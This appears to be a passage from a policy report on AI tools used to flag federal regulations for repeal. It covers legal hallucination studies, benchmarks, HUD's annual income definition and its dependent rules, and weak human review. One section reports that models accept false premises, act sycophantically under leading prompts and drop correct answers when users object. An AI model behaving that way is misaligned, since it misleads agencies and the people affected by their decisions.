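The US government had a similar embarrassment in May 2025 with a report on children's health by the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" Commission. According to Futurism's account, the news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not exist and that other citations misstated what the studies had concluded. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was listed as an author of an apparently nonexistent study on anxiety in adolescents. Nobody has proved that the commission used AI, and careless people can misstate a study without help from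 a model. Officials might rely on this report or Deloitte's when changing policy, though neither report itself repealed a rule.

False content attributed to a real source is harder to catch than an invented source, because a search for the title succeeds. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that lawyers in a case about the Trump administration's mass layoffs filed a brief that cited real cases but included quotations that AI had made up. One lawyer conceded that the "phantom quotations" were inexcusable but maintained that the cases "may have generally supported our position". If they did, a reviewer who quickly looked up each case would find a genuine decision on the right subject and could miss the false quotations.

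The HUD employee described a different kind of error, in which the tool drew the wrong conclusion from a real statute and a real regulation. Checking the citations will not reveal this error, because every citation is correct. The reviewer has to read both texts and redo the legal analysis.

A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the tool marks the calorie rule "not required" because it has confused the ferry statute with an aviation statute. The label is correct, but the explanation could end up in the preamble, where challengers could attack it. Langmack (2025) circulated instructions for staff to explain themselves only if they disagreed with a recommendation. A longer version in HUD's files also calls for a response if they agree with the recommendation but not with the rationale, which is an improvement. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026)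 describes a study in which law students judged the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning on 30 recent European Court of Human Rights cases, not whether it had predicted the outcome.

### What the tests have measured

In *Large Legal Fictions*, one of the best-known early studies, a Stanford-led group (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked general-purpose models specific questions with checkable answers about randomly chosen federal court cases. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models had no legal database to consult, so the study mainly measured how well they remembered case law.

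*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) then tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents before they answer. On more than 200 legal queries, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so the figures include distorted sources as well as invented ones. The two studies used different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure the benefit of retrieval. All these systems are now several generations old.

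Newer research gives models the law and tests whether they can apply it. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests deontic reasoning, which is reasoning about what rules require, permit and forbid. It has 6,232 tasks on US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each prompt contains the relevant rules and the facts. A typical tax question is whether Alice's total exemption for 2015 under section 151(a) equals $4,000.

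The researchers tested eight general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs the model answered the questions directly. In other runs it translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a separate program computed the answer. With Prolog, a person can inspect the code to see how the model interpreted the statute.

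Dou and colleagues report scores for small sets of hard questions, which they selected by automated filtering and then checked by hand. On 35 tax calculations, the best result was 44.4%, from o3. For 78 yes-or-no questions about housing law, they used macro-F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" answers. A perfect score is 100, and flipping a coin on an even mix of questions scores about 50. Models that answered directly scored between 17 and 32, and the best score with Prolog was about 47.

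Scores worse than a coin flip are probably a result of how the researchers chose the questions. A filter that favours questions models tend to get wrong will lower their scores, so these scores don't measure the error rate on ordinary legal questions. The researchers also discarded a question when a model failed twice to write a reference program that gave the known answer, which may have raised the scores by removing some of the hardest questions.

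The results show that models still make errors when given the right statute. Length isn't the main problem either, at least in housing law, where the models misread short passages. The statutes supplied with the hard housing questions averaged 588 tokens, roughly a page, compared with 2,219 for the full set. Across all the domains, a large share of the failures were wrong answers rather than outputs that a computer couldn't run or interpret. In a spreadsheet like HUD's, such a wrong answer would look like any other YES or NO.

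McLaughlin and Scacchi report a much better result. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, was 94% accurate in tests for their database of statutory authorities. The main task was to sort each grant of power as specific or general, which is much easier than working out whether a duty applies after all the definitions and exceptions, so the 94% and the 44.4% could both be right. The database belongs to the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that wants courts to limit agencies' powers, and the accuracy figure comes from the project's own working paper. If that figure holds across the whole database, about 3,400 of the 56,000 entries are wrong.

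The relationship labels in that database, such as "directly mandated", come closest to HUD's question. But McLaughlin and Scacchi don't break down their accuracy figure by label. An agency would need to know how often the model fails to recognize a mandate, and an overall average could hide frequent misses.

Better models and software have reduced invented sources more than other kinds of error. Retrieval gives the model real documents, and a simple database search can confirm that a cited case exists. It is less clear how much better models have become at reading statutes. When both models answered directly on the hard immigration appeals, GPT-5.2 scored 58 and the older GPT-5.1 scored 72. Each score has a margin of error of more than 15 points, so the difference isn't evidence of either decline or progress. More reasoning effort, meaning more computation before the answer, didn't consistently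 help. Developers have released newer models since Dou and colleagues ran their tests, and these may do much better. An agency can find out by testing its chosen model on regulations whose legal basis its own lawyers have already established.

### How the wording of the question changes the answer

A prompt such as "Explain why the monthly drill rule goes beyond the statute" assumes that the rule does go beyond it. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested this sort of problem by asking models questions with false premises, such as why a judge had dissented in a case when that judge had joined the majority. The models often failed to correct the mistake and gave reasons for a dissent that never happened.

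A model may give a weak reading of the law simply because it is following instructions. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher notes that models will probably write weak but arguable legal arguments if the user directs them to. Lawyers routinely do this for clients, and a one-sided memo is useful to a reader who knows it is one-sided, but it becomes a problem when an agency treats it as a neutral finding. Ascher also warns that, over a long conversation, a model may come to treat the user's premises as established background, and that it may abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

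DOGE's instructions leaned towards deletion. One slide in HUD's files, headed "Defining the Criteria for the AI to go After", lists several criteria that require only a suspicion. A regulation qualifies if it "may extend beyond" the statute's scope or "potentially exceeds" federal power. Almost any regulation could meet criteria this loose. Another criterion on the slide covers a regulation that "appears based on" an unlawful delegation of power, but the reviewer guide says "is based on". If the slide matches the prompt, the model was told to flag apparent problems, while the staff who read its output were told that the problems were real.

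It is hard to tell how much this affected the results. A person familiar with the released files told FedScoop that AI tools are "sycophantic", and predicted that prompts favouring deregulation would produce more recommendations to rescind. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. The slide HUD withheld, on the strictness of the compliance test, might give a better idea. Ascher's informal trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested that some newer models resist leading prompts better than others.

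DOGE could easily have measured the effect by running the same 1,083 sections through the tool with a prompt that asked for reasons to keep each one, then counting how many answers changed. A lawyer would need to read closely any section that switched from NO to YES, because its answer had depended on the prompt. HUD's released files describe no such test. Ascher suggests a simpler step, giving reviewers the prompts along with the output so they can see whether the question was leading.

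The format of a prompt can matter as much as its slant. On hard baggage-fee questions in *DeonticBench*, o3 got 38% right when it answered directly and 19% when it had to write a Prolog program. Adding worked examples to the Prolog prompt raised o3's accuracy to 91% and GPT-5.2's from under 3% to 78%. But on hard tax calculations, adding examples cut o3's accuracy from 44% to 15%. An agency therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from one prompt or area of law applies to another. If staff revise the instructions halfway through a project, they need to test the tool again.

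### From an error rate to a list of wrong repeals

Even a low error rate can produce a list with many mistakes. DOGE estimated that there are 200,000 federal regulations, which this example treats as sections. The other figures are invented. Suppose that 40,000 of the sections (20%) are not required by any statute, and that the tool misclassifies 5% of the sections in each group. It correctly flags 38,000 of the 40,000 as "not required", but it also wrongly flags 8,000 of the 160,000 sections that a statute does require. The list then has 46,000 entries, of which 8,000, or 17%, are wrong.

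The same tool looks much better if more of the rulebook is optional, and much worse if less of it is:

| Sections truly not required | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (50%) | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| 40,000 (20%) | 38,000 | 8,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 (5%) | 9,500 | 9,500 | 50% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and GAO's 1999 sample was too small and selective to settle it. A model's score on the immigration set in *DeonticBench* also doesn't show what share of its "successful" predictions would be wrong in practice. The set has equal numbers of successful and dismissed appeals, but only about 20% of appeals were successful in the decisions from which the researchers drew it.

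DOGE's target causes a separate problem, because no tool can find 100,000 optional sections if only 40,000 exist. To reach the target, an agency that started with the 46,000 flagged sections would have to add 54,000 more, and statutes would require at least 52,000 of those.

Assuming equal error rates in both directions understates how many required rules a tool with instructions like DOGE's would wrongly flag, because a prompt that favours deletion should make the model flag more of them and miss fewer optional ones. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the required sections and missed 2% of the optional ones, the list in the 20% case would have about 55,000 entries, and 29% of them would be wrong.

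Real errors would also tend to cluster. Many sections depend on the same few statutory provisions, so a model that misreads one definition may give the same wrong answer for forty sections in a row. Forty matching explanations could easily convince a reviewer that the tool is right.

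## Why do they miss the links between one rule and another?

A tool can correctly find that no statute requires a rule and still recommend a harmful repeal, because other rules may depend on it. These dependencies usually appear only in the text that relies on the rule. The ferry agency's licensing rule for captains mentions the monthly drill, but the drill rule doesn't mention captains' licences, so a model that reads only the drill rule can't detect the connection. Software that searches the whole code for citations can find many such links, but it will miss any that aren't written as citations, and overlooking those can do just as much damage.

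### How one rule comes to rely on another

Rules often share a definition. Suppose the ferry agency defines "passenger vessel" in one section and uses the phrase in forty others, most of which have no cross-reference to the definition. If the agency deletes the definition, all forty still read normally, but nobody can be sure which boats they cover.

An explicit cross-reference is easier to find because it normally gives a number, as in "a drill under section 12". But a reference to "sections 10 to 15" includes section 12 without printing its number, and a reference to "this part" may do the same.

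A repeal meant to lighten the burden on operators can add to it if an exception or safe harbour depends on the repealed rule. A safe harbour protects people from penalties if they meet a stated condition. For example, if ferries that hold the monthly drill may skip an annual safety audit, repealing the drill requirement could take away their only way of avoiding the audit.

Agencies also give legal force to technical standards published by private bodies, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The raft rule might require rafts to meet the 2019 edition of an engineering society's standard without reprinting it, so a model given only the rule has the standard's title but not its contents. The society may also have allowed rafts that take skill to launch because it assumed that crews practise every month. In that case the standard depends on the drill rule, although neither text mentions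 the other.

Other agencies, states and private parties rely on federal rules too. An insurer may require ferry companies to hold "all drills required by federal regulation". If the agency repeals a drill requirement, the contract no longer requires that drill, even though neither party agreed to the change. The effect on a state law depends on its wording. A law that adopts the federal drill rule as it stood in 2015 can keep working after the repeal, but one that adopts the rule "as amended" may not.

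### What would break if HUD deleted its definition of annual income

HUD defines annual income in section 5.609 of title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), or 24 CFR 5.609. The text below is the 4 June 2026 version from *Section 8 and Public Housing* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. HUD counts nearly all the money a family's adult members receive, then lists 28 exclusions, such as payments for the care of foster children. The definition is used mainly for public housing and Section 8, the rent-subsidy programme named after a section of the Housing Act of 1937.

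Suppose a tool marks section 5.609 as "not required" and HUD deletes only that section. The label would probably be wrong, since the current text implements changes Congress made to the Housing Act in 2016. But the damage to the rules linked to it would be the same even if the label were right.

Without section 5.609, the neighbouring sections would fail immediately. Section 5.603 defines annual income only by referring to 5.609, then uses the term to define a "low income family" as one with no more than 80% of the area's median income. Section 5.611 defines adjusted income as annual income under 5.609 minus certain deductions. Section 5.615, which covers families whose welfare payments an agency has cut, adds an amount to the 5.609 total. Section 5.609 also depends on 5.611, because it excludes a dependent student's earnings above the deduction set there. A tool that handles one section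 per row would separate provisions that make sense only together.

The deletion would also remove a safe harbour in 5.609, under which a housing authority doesn't break the income rules merely because it miscalculates a family's monthly adjusted income by $30 or less. A model used to find burdens on housing authorities could easily recommend deleting the section that contains this protection.

Several other HUD programmes use the definition in 5.609. HOME, which funds affordable housing through states and local governments, lets them choose between that definition and the adjusted gross income reported on tax returns, according to the eCFR's *Income determinations*. The Housing Trust Fund offers the same choice in FindLaw's copy of its rule. However, a HOME project must use 5.609 if the local government accepts a housing authority's income figures for tenants with federal rent subsidies.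 If 5.609 were removed, the rule would require these projects to use a definition that no longer existed. A model might miss this and conclude that both programmes could switch to the tax definition.

The Department of Agriculture has no such alternative for its rural rental housing. Its rule, in a copy from Lexaris, uses HUD's 5.609 for annual income, 5.611 for adjusted income and 5.603 for family assets. Another section of the rule requires landlords to collect income information on their application forms "calculated in accordance with" the rule's own annual income provision. The forms therefore depend on HUD's definition indirectly, and a search for "5.609" would not find the section about them.

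Agriculture's response to HUD's last revision shows how slowly a change can spread. HUD published the revision in February 2023. Agriculture proposed matching amendments in June 2025, according to the Rural Housing Service's *Revisions to the Calculation of Annual Household Income and Net Family Assets* (2025). The Rural Housing Service published the final version on 13 April 2026, more than three years after HUD's change. Both departments knew about this link, and the rule cited it by number. HUD could delete 5.609 through a direct final rule in a small fraction of that time.

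### The Treasury link that no citation shows

The federal low-income housing tax credit rewards developers who rent to tenants below an income limit. The Treasury uses HUD's definition of income for these tenants, but the link between the two is in the statutes. *Income Reporting and Definitions*, a 2011 paper by Novey for a group of federal housing agencies, quotes section 142(d) of the tax code, which requires the Treasury to determine income "in a manner consistent with" determinations under Section 8. In the IRS's *Monitoring compliance with low-income housing credit requirements*, the Treasury accordingly tells building owners to calculate tenants' income consistently with "annual income under section 8". HUD runs Section 8 and defines annual income in section 5.609 of its regulations.

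The Treasury rule does not cite 5.609, although it cites HUD's standards for the physical condition of housing as 24 CFR 5.703. A program that collects citations would therefore find a link from the tax credit to HUD's part 5 and could easily appear to have worked. IRS Notice 88-80, an older Treasury document that the City of St. Paul (2022) reprints among its tax-credit exhibits, does cite the income definition, as 24 CFR 813.106. That number was correct in 1987, but a search for the current one would miss the notice.

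Deleting 5.609 would leave no visible gap in the Treasury rule. Owners would still have to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they hold an income certification for each low-income tenant, but they would no longer have HUD's list of what to count as income. Suppose the income limit is $40,000, and a family earns $36,000 in wages and receives $9,000 for looking after a foster child. HUD's list excludes the $9,000, so the family qualifies. Without the list, one owner might count $45,000 and turn the family away, while another might keep using the old exclusions. If the Treasury noticed the problem, it could fix it by writing its own definition.

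People miss this link too. A housing consultant quoted by The Habitat Group, a trade publisher, says tax-credit managers often think HUD's treatment of student aid doesn't apply to them if their building has no Section 8 subsidy. Novey reports that states differ on whether to count part of the earnings of a family member who is about to turn 18, possibly because of confusion about the Section 8 rule. So it would be unfair to compare a model with a lawyer who finds everything. But an experienced tax-credit lawyer already knows about this link, while a model working through one section at a time would have to discover it.

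State agencies also rely on HUD's definitions and guidance. Missouri's housing agency, MHDC, applies the Section 8 definitions to tax credits, HOME and the Housing Trust Fund, according to its *HOTMA Manual* (2026). Illinois's agency, IHDA, based an income calculator for one of its programmes on a chapter of HUD's occupancy handbook, according to its *Community Affairs Income Calculator User Guide* (2020). That chapter, *Determining Income & Calculating Rent* (2007), lists 5.609 as a key regulation. IHDA updates the calculator when its sources change, so if HUD deleted 5.609 without updating the handbook, the calculator might go on applying the old definition for years.

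### What longer context windows and better search can repair

The five steps in HUD's workflow chart do not include a search for rules that rely on the section under review. A model following those steps could identify what 5.609 relies on, since the text cites 5.603, 5.611 and several statutes, but the text shows almost nothing about what relies on 5.609. It mentions the tax credit only because HUD lets housing authorities reuse income figures that other programmes have already worked out. A model could take this to mean that HUD depends on the tax credit, and miss that the tax credit depends on HUD.

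A longer context window helps with nearby links. All the income rules in part 5 fit easily into the window of a current model, which could then detect that 5.611 depends on 5.609. But if DOGE's 200,000 regulations averaged 500 tokens each, the whole code would come to 100 million tokens, a hundred times a window of one million. State manuals, contracts and handbooks would add more.

Even when both provisions are in the context window, the model still has to identify the link between them. Models made errors on page-long statutes in *DeonticBench*, which is a reason to doubt that giving them more text will be enough, although the benchmark doesn't measure how many dependencies a model finds.

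Even a careful reader of the code can also be wrong about what is in force. Section 5.609 gives a threshold of $50,000, above which housing authorities may have to assume a return on a family's assets. HUD adjusts that figure for inflation in a separate table, and for 2026 it is $52,787. The online version of the HOME rule in August 2026 still contained a paragraph on tenants with disabilities that was due to lapse on 1 January. A model with the whole code in its context window could get both points wrong unless it also had the table and checked the date.

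Retrieval can reach beyond the window, but its results depend on the query. A search for "5.609" finds the HOME and Agriculture rules but misses the Treasury's, while a search for "annual income" would find the Treasury rule among a great many passages unrelated to HUD. Similar wording can also suggest a link where the meaning differs. The Treasury warns in its rule that the Rural Housing Service judges eligibility by "adjusted annual income", so the agency's figures may not be suitable for the tax-credit question. Chae and colleagues found similar problems with retrieving linked material in their fire-safety tests.

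A model that can run its own searches should do better than one that receives a single batch of passages. It could follow the tax code to Section 8, look up which department runs Section 8, and open that department's definition. But this is easiest when the search starts at the Treasury rule. An agency planning a repeal starts at 5.609 and has to guess that a tax rule might be relevant before it can look for one.

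### Mapping the law as a network

A citation graph solves the problem of direction for any link written as a citation. A program records every citation in the code and draws an arrow from the citing provision to the cited one. To find what relies on 5.609, staff look up the arrows that point to it. This needs no language model and gives the same answer every time.

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito, Corinna Coupette and colleagues have built such graphs for more than a decade. *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (2010) mapped citations between sections of the Code, using copies from 2008, 2009 and 2010. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) counted 58,000 references in US federal legislation in 1994 and 88,600 in 2018, a rise of 53%. In German federal legislation, the count rose 81%, from 76,900 to 139,100. Some of this growth may reflect a larger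 body of law, and a total doesn't show how many references point to a typical section. But a lawyer who learned the links in 1994 would have many new ones to learn.

Those counts cover statutes, but most of the links around 5.609 run between regulations. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) is closer to what an agency needs because it covers both statutes and regulations in the two countries from 1998 to 2019.

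Researchers often design these maps to show the overall shape of the law, so they can be unsuitable for checking a repeal. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (2025) traces references between the Code's titles, its broad subject divisions, from 1934 to 2023, and finds that the network became denser. To show the main structure more clearly, the researchers used a statistical filter to remove references that could have arisen by chance. That suits a study of a century of legislation, but someone planning a repeal needs the unfiltered list, which the dataset also contains, because the repeal may break an unusual reference that the filter would remove.

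The researchers found references by matching patterns in sentences, so the results depend on how drafters worded the references. A program can match "section 8 of the United States Housing Act of 1937" to its provision in title 42 of the Code. The graph would then have an arrow from the Treasury rule to the Housing Act, but still none to 5.609. To link the two rules, the software would have to look for regulations that carry out the same statute. That search would produce many false leads, and a language model could help sort through them, provided that a lawyer checked the ones it rejected as well as the ones it kept.

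### How small misses add up

Suppose ten provisions rely on a section, and a tool finds each link with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If an agency repealed 300 such sections, the tool would miss at least one link in about 120 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten links to a section, it would need to find each one with about 99.5% probability.

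At least eleven other rules and documents depend on the definition of annual income, so ten is not an extreme number. They are three neighbouring sections; the rules for HOME, the Housing Trust Fund and HUD's housing programme for people with AIDS; the Agriculture and Treasury rules; HUD's handbook; and the Missouri and Illinois materials.

Some links are much harder to find than others. Suppose eight of ten links give a section number and a tool always finds them, but it finds each of the other two only a quarter of the time. The tool finds 85% of the links on average but has only about a 6% chance of finding all ten. An agency that tests a tool should therefore report results separately for links that appear as citations and links that do not.

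Misses may also share a cause, in which case the assumption of independence fails. A tool that misses the tax credit's dependence on Section 8 will probably also miss the Treasury rule and every state tax-credit manual. Shared causes raise the chance that a given repeal has no missed links, but a repeal that does have missed links will have several. Misses also vary in severity, from an outdated entry in a handbook's list of regulations, which hardly matters, to an error that could make a family lose its home.

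### Checks that could run before a repeal

The easiest check is a trial deletion. Software removes the section from a copy of the federal regulations and lists every remaining citation to it, including ranges such as "sections 10 to 15". It then lists every use of a term the section defined. For 5.609, this would flag the HOME and Agriculture rules within minutes. Staff should repeat the search with the section's former numbers, which would find the 1988 tax notice.

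To look for unwritten links, staff can list the statutes behind the section and search for other agencies' rules that mention those statutes by number or name. They can also work through a few realistic cases before and after the deletion. A family with foster-care payments is a good choice because staff can't finish the calculation without the exclusion list. If staff find a dependency, the agency can amend the other rule at the same time or keep the section until the other agency has acted.

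Agencies also need to ask people where the links are. When HUD revised its income rules in the Federal Register's *Housing Opportunity Through Modernization Act of 2016* (2023), it included a chart of which other programmes used each definition, so its staff evidently knew many of the links. OIRA can also help by circulating drafts, but only for significant rules, and Agriculture classed its own income amendments as not significant. State agencies, landlords and insurers hold documents that no federal search will reach. For those links, the public comment period may be the only real check, and it comes too late when an agency issues an interim final rule.

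An agency could also use HUD's chart to test an AI tool. It could give the tool the definition of annual income, ask for a list of everything that relies on that definition, and compare the list with the chart. The agency would have to add the tax credit and the state manuals where the chart omits them, and withhold the chart from the tool. It could then repeat the test on other regulations for which its lawyers have already traced what relies on them, before using the tool on sections that nobody has checked.

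## Does human review catch the errors?

DOGE and the Department of Transportation both relied on staff to correct their tools' errors. Staff can catch some of them, and at least one HUD employee noticed DOGE's tool misreading the law. But reviewers miss errors even when they have a checklist and enough time, and staff at HUD and Transportation worked in conditions that make this more likely. On a list of tens of thousands of proposed repeals, ordinary review could leave thousands of errors.

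### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a lawyer at the ferry agency sees that the tool has wrongly marked the raft inspection rule "not required". To correct the label, she needs time to look for the duty. She needs the whole statute, because the clause the tool quoted may not be the one that matters. She also needs enough legal skill to recognize a duty that Congress wrote without the word "shall", and the power to change the label even if her superiors want the repeal. If any of these is missing, the result is thin review, in which a person signs off without a real chance of changing the outcome.

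Cursory human review predates AI. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check whether debt collectors have met more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge rules against a debtor who hasn't responded. They have about four minutes per case, and the average case file is 55 pages long. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a random sample of 92 requests for such judgments. The court had granted all of them, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

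A quick review is even less useful when the text is polished. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber and judges graded model-written answers to the chamber's entrance exam and found "cardinal errors" in the written judgments. One comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

To catch errors, a careful reader also needs something to compare the text with. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and she caught the error because she read the summary and, presumably, knew the case. A manager who received only the summary would have had nothing to check it against. Reviewers should also know that a model was involved, which the agency head in the humanities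 grants case did not.

### Review at HUD and the Transportation Department

At HUD, deletion was the default and staff had to write a reason for any disagreement, so disagreeing with the tool took more work than agreeing. Asking for reasons is sensible, since a lawyer can assess a reason more easily than a bare "no". But reviewers could leave a row alone either because they fully agreed or because they hadn't read it, and the finished spreadsheet didn't show which.

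A reviewer who checked the tool's reasoning against only the statutes it had read would also miss any relevant material it had not read. The rows went first to policy staff, who know the housing programmes but may not know whether a particular statute creates a duty. According to FedScoop, DOGE offered reviews by legal teams "as needed", a phrase that does not specify who would identify the need.

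At the Transportation Department, the presenter who demonstrated Gemini showed little concern about hallucinations, because staff would deal with them. ProPublica reports that one employee understood this to mean "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Proofreading won't catch most of the errors that matter in a rule, such as a missing finding that raft drills save lives. The department also has fewer attorneys left, so each would have more drafts to check. Justin Ubert, an official at the department's transit agency, predicted that people would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

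Neither account shows how carefully staff did the work. A HUD lawyer may have spent a day on one row. But the plans depended on conscientious staff to make up for the instructions and the staff shortage.

### Reading a comment in 1.3 seconds

DOGE estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take 36 hours without SweetREX and 2.4 hours with it, according to FedScoop. That is at most about 1.3 seconds per comment without the tool and 0.09 seconds with it. Nobody can read a comment letter in 1.3 seconds, so even the slower estimate can't reflect people reading them all. A former Labor Department employee called the 36-hour baseline "wildly incorrect" and said the work often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to publish quickly.

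Duplicates could explain part of the gap. Campaign groups often organize thousands of copies of the same letter, and staff need to read only one. If 95,000 of the 100,000 comments were copies, the other 5,000 would get 26 seconds each without the tool and less than two seconds with it. Neither is enough time to read a letter from a captains' association with several pages on licensing. If, as seems more likely, the 36 hours cover the whole process for one section, staff would have even less time for each comment.

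In 2.4 hours, staff could realistically read only the model's summaries of groups of comments. They could tell whether a summary was clear, but not whether it had left out the captains' letter.

### Automation bias in the laboratory and at work

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both mistakes before language models existed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. HUD's written reasons also take extra effort, though a lawyer with a professional duty at stake may be more willing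 to make that effort.

Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgment also affects how often they catch its errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave its view of each defendant's guilt, and in the third case that view contradicted the statements. Half the participants saw the AI's view before giving their own judgment and half afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's view first.

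Most of that advantage disappeared once the first group also saw the AI's answer. When they could confirm or change it, only 43.2% chose correctly, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, only 25 people accepted the wrong answer outright, while 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, apparently as a compromise between the AI and the witnesses. A reviewer who must answer YES or NO can't choose "medium", so the experiment doesn't show how people inclined to compromise would answer.

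The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Studies of that kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the strongest results came from paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public, and suggests that training can reduce the risk.

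Even expert reviewers may not judge independently of the software. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials probably don't know how often it is wrong, because the software doesn't show them.

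These studies suggest that a government lawyer who has time to check familiar law will resist a bad recommendation better than most experimental subjects. With hundreds of rows to finish by Friday, the same lawyer would probably do little better than the online workers.

### What happens when lawyers use the tools

Trials with law students show that AI assistance makes legal work faster, but its effect on accuracy depends on the task. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomized trial, found that GPT-4 produced large gains in speed but only slight, inconsistent gains in quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, used two newer tools: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering.

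In that trial, 127 students completed six assignments, and both tools raised the quality of four of them. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that the improvement was mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The submitted work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. These numbers are small, but each error remained after a trained person had decided that the document was ready. A supervisor who judged the work by its clarity would have trusted it more, with little evidence that it was more accurate.

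AI revision can also damage good work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students in which those with weak memos often improved them by revising with AI, but those with strong memos sometimes made them worse. An experienced rule writer who accepts a model's edits may therefore introduce errors. In the same trial, students who had used AI early on did better on a later analysis without it, which is some evidence that using AI doesn't necessarily erode skill.

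After their audit, Worledge and colleagues ran the trial closest to regulatory review. They built an assistant with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to check a debt-collection file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it extracts relevant quotes and tables, confirms that they appear in the file, and then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer sees the recommendation and the quotes. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave half of them the assistant, and allowed up to ten minutes per case.

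Students with the assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 6.0% (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement. They identified 17 of 18 cases where the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

Having a person make the final decision, however, changed accuracy very little. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, and on the seventh they were two points less accurate. None of these differences was statistically significant. Most of the improvement over unaided review therefore came from the tool.

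The students also did badly on chain of title, the requirement that most resembles tracing legal authority. To check it, a reviewer has to confirm every sale of the debt from the original lender to the company that is suing. Students missed half of the chain-of-title defects with or without the assistant. There were only six such defects, so this is weak evidence, but following the sales from one document to the next takes the same kind of reasoning a lawyer needs to find a duty in another statute.

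*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course. A district with median exposure to judges who had both JudgeGPT and the specific training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

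A fall in appeals is good news but weak evidence about unnoticed errors. Litigants appeal when they believe the judge was wrong and can afford to challenge the decision. If the assistant led a judge to overlook an obscure provision, the losing side might never find out. Repeals are weak evidence too, because a family that loses its rent subsidy may not know that the agency misread a statute.

### Can oversight make a bad tool easier to adopt?

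Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2021). The policies assume that people will recognize and correct bad outputs, but he finds that the evidence doesn't support this. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which he argues can do harm. An agency can adopt a tool that it couldn't otherwise justify by promising that a person will make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

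Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, before DOGE sent out the spreadsheets, it would have had to show how many wrong recommendations HUD's reviewers could catch.

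Recent experiments support the claim that oversight lends legitimacy to flawed tools. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than those by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed process seem acceptable. Their experiments measured public opinion about court-like decisions, and a judge reviewing a repeal may be harder to satisfy.

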